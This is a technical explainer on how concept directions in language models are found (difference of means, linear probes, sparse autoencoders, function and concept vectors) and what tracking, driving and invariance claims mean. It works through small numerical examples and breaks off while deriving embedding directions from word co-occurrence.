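# What learned concept directions in language models represent, and what co-activation methods can and cannot show

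## How concept directions are found and what co-activation methods count

A concept direction is a direction in a language model's internal activation space that researchers take to represent a concept, such as toxicity, plural number or "bird". Researchers use these directions to monitor a model, change what it writes and describe how it reaches an answer. Many methods for finding them use some form of counting to identify what occurs together: words that appear near one another in text, parts of a network that are active on the same input, or activations that accompany a label a person has assigned. The resulting direction therefore depends on the model, on what researchers counted and on the texts they used.

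### Activations, features and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers (several thousand in large models), and passes the vector through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models, each layer computes an update from the token's vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds it to the token's vector. This running total is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. Because each update depends on earlier tokens, "bank" has a different activation after "river" than after "savings".

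A single entry in that list of numbers may not mean anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) explains why with a thought experiment on word vectors. If we apply a random linear transformation to the whole space and undo it in the weights that come next, the model computes the same outputs, even though the entries are all different. The same is true of the residual stream, so researchers look for meaningful directions, which may be at any angle to the axes.

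Their working assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. In the form that Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, give for work with sparse autoencoders, it reads

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation, b is a constant offset, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is a non-negative number that measures how strongly that feature is present. For a text about a happy cat, f would be positive for "cat" and "happy" and zero for almost every other feature. The features may be complicated functions of the text; only the step from features to activation is linear. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, call this picture a "bag of features" because the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum.

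There is a decent argument for expecting something like the linear representation hypothesis to hold. A layer typically begins with a linear operation, so it can pick out a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction, and would need several steps otherwise. But the hypothesis is vague until "feature" is defined, and Elhage and colleagues say they have no settled definition. They consider three: any function of the input, any property that people understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They use the third and concede that it is slightly circular. They also note that whether a representation is linear depends on how features are defined. Here, a feature is a property the model itself encodes, whether or not anyone has found it.

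### Why directions overlap

A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, and a model presumably needs far more concepts than it has dimensions. But the number of *almost* perpendicular directions a space can hold grows exponentially with n, so a model can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a small network that was given five features to represent in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were present most of the time, but kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

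Superposition causes interference between features. Suppose five features are represented by arrows of length one from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners, so that neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the activation measured along each arrow is 1 for feature 1, about 0.31 for each of its neighbours and about −0.81 for the other two. A threshold slightly above 0.31 removes every false reading. If features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, they partly cancel, and the reading for each falls to about 0.19. Feature 2, which is absent but lies between them, has a reading of about 0.62, so it is the only feature above the same threshold. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) collects such overlaps in an interference matrix, with one off-diagonal entry for each pair of directions.

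Superposition relies on few features being active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calculates how many dimensions it requires. Let m be the number of features and k the maximum number active together. If features can be read with a non-linear procedure, about k·log(m/k) dimensions suffice, up to a constant factor. If each feature must be readable with a single linear measurement, about k²·log m suffice, and no arrangement can do much better. The total number of features can therefore be very large, but the number active at once has to stay small. The result also separates two claims that the literature often merges: that a model writes its features linearly, and that they can be read linearly.

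### Directions from labelled examples

The simplest way to get a direction is to collect texts with the concept and texts without it, average the activations in each group, and subtract:

v = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

This is the difference of means, which needs no training. A linear probe is a classifier trained to tell the two groups apart, usually by logistic regression. It learns a set of weights w and a cut-off, and it assigns an activation x to the concept when the dot product of w and x exceeds the cut-off. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) explains that w is perpendicular to the boundary between the groups.

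The two estimate different things, so one is not a refined version of the other. Garg and colleagues show this with a drawing of a two-dimensional case, to which we can add numbers. Suppose a model has two features, "cat" with direction (1, 0) and "happy" with direction (1, 1), and no offset. Four texts cover the combinations.

| Text | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
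| Cat, not happy | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Happy cat | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Happy, no cat | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The two cat texts average (1.5, 0.5) and the other two average (0.5, 0.5). The difference is (1, 0), which is exactly what the model adds when a cat is present. But this vector detects cats poorly, because the cat text that is not happy and the happy text without a cat both score 1. The vector (1, −1) detects cats perfectly, and a logistic probe with little regularisation moves toward it. Garg and colleagues call (1, 0) the representation vector and (1, −1) the probe vector. A good probe vector has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors, but it can point in a different direction from its own feature's representation vector. In this example, the cat feature's probe and representation vectors are 45 degrees apart.

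Changing the texts can change the direction found, even if the model stays the same. If four in five cat texts are happy, and one in five texts without cats is, the group means become (1.8, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.2). Their difference is (1.6, 0.6), which has rotated about 21 degrees toward "happy". The probe can still use (1, −1), because all four combinations of the two features still occur. But if every cat text is happy and no other text is, the only activations are (2, 1) and (0, 0), and both methods return the direction (2, 1). Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) state in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that, in general, if two features occur in exactly the same texts, nobody can disentangle them from those texts.

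One remedy is to write the texts in pairs that differ only in the concept, so that the subtraction cancels whatever each pair shares, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Any other difference remains after the subtraction, so if the cat version is also a little more cheerful, the result includes that cheerfulness.

In real models, too, these methods can give very different directions for the same concept. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models settle conflicts between instructions, derived directions by difference of means, by a variant that corrects for how the activations scatter, and by logistic regression. All three separated the classes cleanly. On a scale where 1 means the same line and 0 means a right angle, the average absolute cosine was 0.07 between the plain difference of means and the logistic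 direction, 0.02 between the plain and corrected differences, and 0.30 between the corrected difference and the logistic direction. In a space of thousands of dimensions, many directions separate the same two groups, so good accuracy does not identify a unique direction.

Which method to prefer depends on the purpose. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) argues for the difference of means when the aim is to find the direction the model itself uses. It warns that a second feature that varies independently of the label can tilt a logistic regression probe away from the direction of interest, as in the cat example. In its experiments on true and false statements, the two methods classified about equally well, but the mean-difference directions had more effect on the model's outputs. The difference of means may also give more consistent estimates. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages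 with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026), estimates of a concept's direction in English agreed at 0.72 for mean differences and 0.18 for probe weights in one model, and at 0.46 and 0.37 in another. However, the study chose its layers to maximise the agreement of mean differences, so the comparison favoured that method.

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, either by adding a multiple of a concept direction or by removing the activations' component along that direction. The remaining layers then compute from the changed activations. If this makes the output more or less toxic, for example, the direction has some causal effect on toxicity, though it may also carry other information.

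One supervised method drew wide notice in 2026. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues posted *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) as a preprint and published it in *Science* in February 2026. It uses a Recursive Feature Machine, which starts from the same labelled activations but fits a flexible, non-linear predictor f to them. At each training activation the procedure computes the gradient of f, the direction in which a small nudge would change the prediction most. It then forms the matrix

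M = average of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

which records the directions to which the predictor is sensitive. The procedure reweights the space by M, fits the predictor again and repeats. The concept direction is the leading eigenvector of M for the best predictor, roughly the line along which the predictions change most. Had f been linear, its gradient would be the same everywhere and this eigenvector would simply be the weight vector of a linear probe.

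UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that the team extracted directions for 512 concepts, including fears, moods and locations. Finding and steering a concept took fewer than 500 training samples and under a minute on one graphics processor. However, f is a predictor the researchers fitted on top of the language model, and M measures how f responds to a small change in its input. Only the steering experiments can test how the language model itself responds.

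### Directions without labels: sparse autoencoders

All these methods begin with a concept that someone has chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) begins with none. It is a small network trained on a large stock of activations to rebuild each one from a few entries in a long learned dictionary. In the version Bolik and colleagues describe, the encoder computes

F(x) = τ(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

and the decoder returns W_d F(x) + b_d. The encoder takes one linear measurement of x for each dictionary entry. The threshold τ then sets low values to zero. The decoder multiplies each surviving value by its entry's direction, a column of W_d, and adds up the results. Each dictionary entry, with its direction, is a latent.

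An SAE with two latents and no offsets can represent the cat example. Its encoder uses the measurement vectors (1, −1) and (0, 1), and its decoder uses the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1). The happy cat's activation (2, 1) then produces latent values 1 and 1, and the decoder rebuilds 1·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1) = (2, 1). Each latent therefore has a probe vector in the encoder and a representation vector in the decoder, and the two can differ. People usually mean the decoder vector when they refer to a latent's direction.

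A real SAE has many more latents than the activation has dimensions, and without some further demand there would be endless ways to rebuild each activation. Sparsity is that demand. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, describe the two usual ways to impose it. One adds a penalty to the training objective,

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(sum of the latent values)

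where x̂ is the rebuilt activation and a larger λ leaves fewer latents active. The other keeps the K largest values for each activation and zeroes the rest. Neither refers to meaning. The hope is that the cheapest description of an activation will turn out to use the model's own features, and the training objective does not check whether it does.

It helps to distinguish "latent" from "feature", as Bolik and colleagues do. A latent is something the SAE learned, and it may or may not match a feature of the model. Much of the literature calls both "features", which assumes that they match. Latents are also unlabeled, so researchers usually show another language model some texts that strongly activate a latent and ask what the texts have in common.

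When the concept is known in advance, SAEs have tended to perform worse than simpler tools. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested concept detection on 500 concepts, and several baselines, including logistic regression and plain prompting, beat the SAE. Peng, Movva and colleagues attribute this to the SAE's reconstruction, which holds less information for a classifier to use than the original activation does. They argue that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts nobody thought to look for. Radhakrishnan, of the *Science* paper, told MIT News that unsupervised search is like fishing with a big net, while his own supervised method is like using bait for the right fish. However, a supervised method will return a direction for any label it receives, even one for which the model has no single feature.

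### What the methods count

People use "co-occurrence" for at least three different counts. They share some arithmetic, and their inputs have little in common.

Word co-occurrence counts how often each pair of words appears close together in a large corpus, such as within a five-word window. "Cat", for example, often appears near "vet" and "purr". The counts come only from the corpus and don't involve a language model. The resulting table records which words appeared near each other, but not their order or anything else about the sentence. Compressing the table gives each word a short vector, and directions in the space of these vectors can look very much like those found in language models.

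Co-activation methods count which parts of a network are active together, most often the latents of an SAE. The researcher runs texts through the model, passes the activations to the SAE and records which latents are above zero on each token. Bolik and colleagues call the set of active latents a signature. If one word has the signature {3, 17, 42} and another has {17, 42, 90}, they share two of four distinct latents, an overlap of 0.5. A signature omits activation strengths, so a latent at 0.1 counts the same as one at 40. For a longer text, Bolik and colleagues take the union of its tokens' signatures, which also omits which token each latent came from. The count misses anything the SAE failed to reconstruct. It also depends on the language model, the SAE and the choice of texts, and a high count is not enough to tell which of them is responsible.

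The difference of means, the linear probe and the Recursive Feature Machine all measure association with a label. Their input is a set of activations, each labelled according to a human judgement. The difference of means keeps only the centres of the two groups and discards all variation within them. The other two methods use the individual examples but ignore whatever does not help to predict the label. A larger risk than losing this information is that all three methods also pick up anything that happens to accompany the label, whether or not the person who assigned it had that in mind. *How Language Models Choose Sides* checks for this by using a baseline classifier that had access only to surface properties of the prompts. The best probe scored 0.97, which was 17 points above the baseline, a real gain but far smaller than a comparison with chance would suggest.

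The three counts are also not independent. Words that often occur together in a corpus will tend to activate latents on the same texts, and a person who collects texts about cats will also collect mentions of vets and purring. Agreement between two of the counts is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because both may reflect the same pattern in the text.

To interpret a direction found by this kind of count, we need to distinguish what the model *encodes*, what the method *recovers*, and what we *claim* when we label the direction. In the example of the lopsided cat texts, the model encodes two features, "cat" and "happy". The difference of means recovers (1.6, 0.6), a blend of the two, and we label it "cat". We can easily check all three because the example starts with a list of the model's features, but nobody has such a list for a trained language model.

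## Tracking a concept, driving behaviour and staying the same across contexts

Researchers who say that a direction represents a concept may mean any of three things. *Tracking* means the direction is active when the concept is present and inactive otherwise. *Driving* means changing the activation along the direction changes the model's output in ways related to the concept. *Invariance* means the model uses the same direction for the concept whatever the wording, language or format of the text. Each claim needs its own experiment, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

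In the cat example, adding the direction (1, 0) to an activation adds a cat, but the direction detects cats poorly, so it drives behaviour without tracking the concept. A direction can also track a concept without driving behaviour. For example, a model that rates film reviews may represent whether each sentence has a plural subject, and a probe may read this off perfectly, even though the rating doesn't depend on it.

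A direction can track a concept or drive behaviour without being invariant across contexts. Suppose a model marks cats with (1, 0) in English text and (0, 1) in French text, and text without cats has the activation (0, 0). A probe trained on English finds every English cat but misses every French one. A probe trained on both languages can learn (1, 1), which scores text with cats 1 and all other text 0. A single probe can therefore track a concept in both languages even though the model has no common direction for it. If the later layers use only the first number in English and only the second in French, steering with (1, 0) produces cats in English but does nothing in French. A model could also write the same direction in every language and format without any later layer reading it, in which case the direction would be invariant but would not drive behaviour.

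### Defining a concept by its effect on the output

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) defines concept directions by their relation to the words a model is about to write. It treats a concept as something that can vary while the rest of the output stays fixed, such as male versus female or English versus French. "King" and "queen" form a counterfactual pair for gender because they differ only in gender. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains that two concepts are causally separable if intervening on one does not affect the distribution of the other. Gender and language are separable because "king" can become "queen" without changing language, or the French "roi" without changing gender.

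The definition relies on how a model chooses its next token. The model has an output vector u for every token in its vocabulary, and it gives token y a probability proportional to exp(x · u_y), where x is the final activation. The log odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore

x · (u_queen − u_king)

If the differences for all male–female pairs are positive multiples of one vector m, then x · m measures how strongly the model prefers the female word in any of those pairs. m therefore acts as a linear probe for the gender of the next word.

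Park and colleagues define a second vector, s, for steering. Adding s to x must make the female word more likely and leave the odds for every separable concept unchanged. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this condition causal selectivity. It means that s · m must be positive and that s must be perpendicular to the measuring vector of every separable concept. However, s and m need not point the same way, as a made-up vocabulary of four words shows.

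| Word | Output vector | Change in score after adding (1, −1) to x | Change in score after adding (1, 0) to x |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| queen | (1, −1) | +2 | +1 |
| roi | (0, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| reine | (1, 0) | +1 | +1 |

The measuring vector for gender is (1, −1), which is the difference between "queen" and "king" and between "reine" and "roi". Adding it to the activation multiplies the odds of a female word by about 7.4, but also divides the odds of French by about 2.7. Adding the steering vector, (1, 0), makes female words more likely in both languages without changing the odds of French. The measuring and steering vectors are 45 degrees apart, like the probe and representation vectors in the cat example.

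That angle depends on a choice of coordinates, because a linear transformation of the output vectors that is undone in the activations changes the angles but none of the probabilities. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is really a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same. Park and colleagues deal with the problem by choosing a geometry, the causal inner product, in which separable concepts are perpendicular. Park and colleagues estimate it from the covariance of the output vectors across the vocabulary:

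⟨m, m′⟩ = mᵀ Cov(u)⁻¹ m′

Multiplying m by the inverse covariance also converts it into the steering vector. When the four words above are weighted equally, (1, −1) becomes (4, 0), which points in the steering vector's direction, (1, 0).

Their experiments used Meta's open model LLaMA-2. Differences within counterfactual pairs were more closely parallel to the concept's direction than differences within random pairs, which supports the claim that a shared direction exists. The evidence that separable concepts have perpendicular directions is weaker. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a LessWrong post, objects that the perpendicularity appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. Two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, so the finding needs a comparison with concepts that are not separable.

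The definition also covers fewer concepts than people usually want to study. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that it works only for two-valued concepts with single-token pairs. Truthfulness has no such pairs. The same paper notes that one pair can fit several concepts, as with "king" and "roi", which differ in both language and how common they are.

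### Information, use and error

Park and colleagues' definition is about a model's output, whereas Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks when part of a model represents a property of its input. She takes three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science: the activations carry information about the property, the model uses that information in its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property.

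If a probe can predict a concept on new texts, that is enough to show that the activations carry information about it. Suppose half the sentences in a test set have plural subjects, so there is one bit of uncertainty about whether an unseen sentence's subject is plural. If a probe's average loss on these sentences is 0.2 bits, the activations must remove at least 0.8 bits of that uncertainty, and a better probe might show that they remove more.

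To test whether a model uses a piece of information, a researcher removes it and checks whether the model does worse. Harding gives the example of "The man with the children … at us", where BERT, an early language model, has to choose between "waves" and "wave". If BERT relies on whether the nouns are singular or plural, erasing this information should leave the two forms about equally likely.

This is hard because nobody knows how the later layers read number. An edit that defeats one probe may leave information that those layers can still use. Harding therefore requires an edit that makes *every* successful probe of a plausible kind less certain. She suggests plausible probes are linear and as small as possible, but treats both conditions as open to revision. The edit must also leave other information intact. If it damages BERT's information about which noun is the subject, a worse answer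 does not show that BERT used number.

The misrepresentation criterion is meant to help explain a model's errors. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone explains the error by saying BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation only makes sense if an activation can misrepresent a word. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the three criteria to a small network that has to compare items, such as the expressions on two faces, as one step in a larger task. When part of the network is in the state that normally goes with "same" but the inputs differ, it is natural to describe that part as misrepresenting the inputs, which helps explain the network's wrong answer.

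Harding's account and Park and colleagues' definition disagree most clearly about error. Suppose a model reads about a queen and is about to write "king". On Park and colleagues' definition, the measuring vector for gender correctly gives a male reading, because it measures which word the model is more likely to write. On Harding's account, the activations behind that choice may misrepresent the queen's gender. Park and colleagues also require a single direction, while Harding's criteria apply to a whole pattern of activations, and linearity is only a guess about how the later layers read that pattern.

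Harding's criteria are also relative to a task, so a model may represent plural number when it checks grammar but not when it rates films. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a general account of representation should avoid this relativity. It also drops the misrepresentation criterion, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. For claims about particular directions, though, relativity to a task seems right, because an edit's effect on one task is poor evidence about its effect on another.

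Neither account requires a representation to stay the same when the prompt format changes. Park and colleagues require the same measuring vector for "king" and "queen" as for "roi" and "reine", but their definition places no condition on how a prompt is laid out. Harding's criteria can be met separately for each task.

### Function vectors and concept vectors

*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) and *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) both test invariance directly. The prompts in both give a few examples of a relation and leave the last answer blank, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?". The model has to infer that the relation is "antonym" and answer "dirty".

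The researchers compared two vectors, each the sum of the outputs of a few attention heads, which are the parts of a transformer layer that carry information from one token to another. They chose the heads differently for each vector.

Todd and colleagues, who introduced the *function vector* in 2024, chose its heads by activation patching. They ran the model on intact prompts and recorded each head's average output. Then they ran it on prompts with the relation scrambled, such as "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?", replaced one head's output with its recorded average and measured how much the probability of "dirty" rose. They built the function vector from the heads with the largest effects.

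For a *concept vector*, they chose heads by representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For each head, they computed how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts, then correlated these similarities with a table that had a 1 for pairs illustrating the same concept and a 0 for all other pairs. A head scores well if it gives similar outputs for antonym prompts in English, in French and in multiple choice, and different outputs for other relations. The score does not depend on whether the head affects the answer.

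The 2026 study covered four models (Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion) and seven relations: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. Each relation appeared in three formats: English word pairs, word pairs in or into another language, and English multiple choice. Each combination of relation and format had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050.

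Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between word pairs and multiple choice. In the larger Llama model, they grouped by format rather than relation, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 within a group. Concept vectors grouped by relation, but format still had some effect, as shown by the corresponding average of 0.55. The five attention heads with the most effect on the answer and the five that best tracked the relation did not overlap in any of the four models, and the two top-twenty lists shared at most four heads.

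The concept vectors are stable partly because the researchers picked the heads for stability. The steering experiments are better evidence because they used new prompts. These prompts mixed two relations, for example antonyms and English-to-French translation, and ended with a word to which either could apply. When the last word was "salty", the larger Llama model gave a probability of 49% to the first token of the French translation and 2% to the antonym "sweet". The researchers then added an antonym vector from each of the three formats. The table lists the token whose probability rose most.

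| Source of the antonym vector | With the function vector | With the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| French word pairs | "su", up 31 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
| English multiple choice | an opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

The "su" is probably the start of "sucré", French for "sugary", so the function vector taken from French prompts carried both "antonym" and "French". The one from multiple-choice prompts mostly carried a tendency to start the answer with a bracket. All three would look like "antonym directions" if someone tested each only in the format it came from.

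This is a single query, and the researchers had used antonym prompts to tune the steering strength and the number of heads. But across the other relations and models too, function vectors usually had larger effects when the formats matched, and concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects. In a test with Spanish prompts, a concept vector taken from English antonyms steered the model toward the Spanish antonym. The vector seems to have strengthened the antonym relation, while the prompt determined the language.

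In the earlier study, an antonym vector taken from multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect on mixed prompts, whether it was a function vector or a concept vector. The later study selected its settings for the best average effect across all formats, which may partly explain its more favourable result.

Concept vectors work only if the relation is already in the prompt. In the earlier study, when the prompt contained no examples, function vectors scored about 58% in the larger Llama model and concept vectors 2%; in the smaller model the figures were 50% and 14%. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one that is already under way. "Driving" behaviour therefore needs a more specific definition, because a direction may shift the balance between two candidate behaviours without being able to produce either on its own.

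Function vectors for different formats are nearly orthogonal, but the model apparently still uses some of the same heads across formats, with those heads writing in different directions. When the researchers moved activations from prompts in one format to scrambled prompts in another, the heads with the largest effects were again mostly function-vector heads, and never concept-vector heads. Moving activations from multiple choice to English word pairs raised the probability of the right answer by up to 0.23, but the reverse raised it by only 0.02.

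### Concepts with no invariant direction

The 2025 study, which used only the two Llama models, states the condition for invariance as f(t(x)) = f(x), where x is an input that expresses the concept, f is the network's encoding of it and t is any change, such as translation, that preserves the concept. A network that returned the same vector for every text would satisfy this, so the condition is only interesting if different concepts also get different vectors.

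The antonym and category relations came close to meeting it. Concept vectors for the same relation had an average similarity of 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between word pairs and multiple choice, both higher than the similarity between different relations. The vectors often matched the right relation whether the model's answer was correct (168 answers) or incorrect (132).

The researchers found no invariant direction for "previous" and "next". No attention head had a correlation above 0.16 with the table of shared concepts for these two, compared with 0.75 for the best head on the verbal relations. The larger model still scored 98% on items from familiar lists, such as the day after Monday, and 62% on puzzles where it had to name the item before or after an asterisk in a row of symbols.

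Opiełka and colleagues link the missing direction to poor generalisation. They gave the larger model letter puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ghi become?" and shuffled the alphabet the puzzles used. Accuracy was 35% with the normal alphabet, 10% at the lowest level of shuffling and zero at the two highest levels. The drop is what we would expect if the model had memorised particular lists and had no general idea of "next". The missing direction and the poor generalisation occur together, but the experiment didn't test whether one causes the other.

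The comparison with antonyms is also not quite fair. An antonym task is still the same task in French, but recalling that Tuesday follows Monday is a different operation from finding the item to the right of an asterisk, even if "next" describes both. The failure may therefore be partly due to the researchers' concept. The method also looks only for linear structure, and the authors accept that the models might encode "previous" and "next" in some other way.

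### Predicting a behaviour and steering it

These studies are also evidence that the direction that best predicts a behaviour may be poor at producing it. A concept vector is better for identifying which relation a prompt illustrates, while a function vector is better for making the model carry out that relation, provided the format matches. *The Geometry of Truth* reports a milder case, in which two kinds of direction classified true and false statements about equally well but differed in their effect on output.

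Geometry explains part of the gap, as the four-word example showed. In his talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Victor Veitch made the same point by distinguishing two representation spaces. The direction from one acts as a probe, and the direction from the other acts as a steering vector. But geometry can't explain why different attention heads produce the two vectors. If it explained the whole gap, the inverse covariance would convert one vector into the other.

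Opiełka and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that some heads detect the relation and others carry it out. They cite Lindsey and colleagues, who found one feature that is active when a text mentions capital cities and another that is active just before the model names one. The second is that the concept vectors belong to a backup circuit that normally contributes little. The two sets of heads sit in similar layers, which fits a backup circuit somewhat better than detection followed by execution, but the experiments don't settle it. A third possibility is that a model keeps transformed copies of a feature, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features, so that a probe finds one copy while the output depends on another.

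A direction's success as a probe or monitor is not a reason to expect it to steer the model well, or vice versa.

### How cleanly a direction tracks its concept

The claim that a concept direction is "active when the concept is present" needs qualification, even if it is only a claim about tracking. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) used images and texts in which people had marked where a concept occurs. They scored every token (in images, a small patch) by its dot product with the concept direction, then compared the scores of tokens inside the marked regions with those of tokens from samples without the concept.

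The scores of tokens with and without the concept overlap heavily. In the OpenSurfaces image dataset, only about 40% of the tokens with the concept, at the best layer, scored above a cut-off that 2% of the tokens without it exceeded. The rest were hard to tell from background. Similarly, in a text passage that people had marked as expressing joy, a few tokens had very high scores for joy, but many others scored no higher than tokens from joyless passages. A direction can also be active on the wrong object. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the direction for "person" was fairly active on the dog.

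Some of this overlap may come from the labels. If someone labels a whole sentence joyful, every "the" and "of" in it counts as a joyful token, but a low score on "of" is hardly a failure of the direction. Whatever causes the overlap, anyone who reads a heat map of these scores token by token will often be misled.

The scores are much more useful for detecting whether a concept occurs *anywhere* in a text. Goldberg and colleagues found that most images with a concept contained at least one token above the 2% cut-off. But that cut-off is too lenient for a detector. If tokens were independent, a 100-token text without the concept would have an 87% chance of containing at least one token above it. They therefore raised the threshold and predicted that the concept was present if any token exceeded it. For most concepts, detection was best when only the highest-scoring 5–10% of tokens with the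 concept passed.

They compared this rule with four other ways of scoring a whole text, including averaging over all tokens and using only the last one, and with asking the model directly. They measured F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On three text datasets, their rule scored 0.64, 0.70 and 0.45, while the best alternative scored 0.55, 0.58 and 0.35. Averaging scored lower than the best alternative on all three, which is a reason for caution about methods that average activations over a text before looking for a direction. The rule's own scores are far from perfect, so the strongest tokens are still an imperfect signal, though a better one than the rest.

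Goldberg and colleagues trace the pattern to attention heads that attend to tokens with high scores for a concept and write more of the same concept back. In their simplified model of such a head, the gap between two tokens' scores grows at each layer:

new gap = (1 + c·V) × old gap

Here c is a positive number for the strength of the head, and V measures how much the scores vary among the tokens that receive attention. When a few scores are already well above the rest, the gaps at the top grow fastest, so a small group of tokens ends up with much higher scores than the others. These scores would level off after enough layers, but real models seem to end before that happens. To check this account, the researchers disabled such heads and found that the gap between the top tokens and the others shrank more than when they disabled random heads. The mathematical model does not explain why a few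 tokens start with higher scores.

Detection with SAE latents was still competitive, but unlike with the other kinds of direction, it hardly mattered whether the threshold admitted a small or a large share of the tokens with the concept. Goldberg and colleagues think this is because SAE training already favours sparse activity. For the other kinds of direction, a claim about tracking is incomplete without a threshold and a statement of whether it applies to each token or to the whole text.

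## How word co-occurrence produces concept directions

Word embeddings are short vectors made by compressing a table of word co-occurrence counts. They are an older, simpler counterpart to language model activations. Because the counts are the only input, we can calculate which directions a corpus will produce, such as one for gender, and then ask how much finding the same directions in a language model tells us about that model.

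### From counts to vectors

Raw counts mostly show how common words are, because "the" appears near almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with what chance would give:

PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

P(i, j) is the share of all nearby pairs that consist of words i and j, and P(i) and P(j) are the two words' individual shares. If "bird" and "nest" appear together three times as often as expected by chance, their PMI is log 3, or about 1.1. PMI is zero for words that co-occur at chance level and negative for words that co-occur less often.

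word2vec, the embedding method that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, never computes PMI. In one common version, it learns to tell real neighbouring pairs from randomly drawn ones. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proved in 2014 that this comes to nearly the same thing. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, summarise their result as

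w_i · c_j ≈ PMI(i, j) − log k

where w_i is the vector of word i, c_j is a separate vector for word j as a neighbour, and k is the number of random pairs for each real pair. In other words, word2vec approximately factorises the PMI table: it finds short vectors whose dot products reproduce the table, up to a constant. The match is only approximate because a few hundred numbers per word can't capture a row with an entry for every word in the vocabulary.

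PMI is minus infinity for two words that never occur together. Nava and Wyart work with a bounded version, the normalised co-occurrence matrix M*:

M*(i, j) = 2(R − 1) / (R + 1), where R = P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))

For "bird" and "nest", R is 3 and M* is 1. M* is 0 for words that co-occur at chance level and −2 for words that never co-occur. Near chance level, M* and PMI are almost equal. A simplified word2vec with one vector per word and a squared-error loss learns to reproduce M* directly.

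The best way to reproduce such a table with short vectors is to use its eigenvectors. An eigenvector φ assigns a number to every word in such a way that multiplying the table by φ only rescales φ. The scale factor is the eigenvalue λ. An embedding with d dimensions keeps the d eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues, and coordinate μ of word i is

W(i, μ) = √λ_μ · φ_μ(i)

### A direction worked out by hand

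Suppose the vocabulary has only four words, with these values of M*:

| | bird | fish | flower | tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| fish | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| flower | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| tree | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

The table has four eigenvectors, shown here before we rescale them to length one:

| Contrast | bird | fish | flower | tree | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
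| None (all words alike) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Animals against plants | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1.2 |
| Bird against fish | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Flower against tree | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.6 |

As a check, multiplying the row for "bird" by the animal–plant contrast gives 1 + 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.2, which is 1.2 times the contrast's entry for "bird". This contrast has a larger eigenvalue than the bird–fish contrast because the 0.4 that "bird" and "fish" share raises the first eigenvalue and lowers the second.

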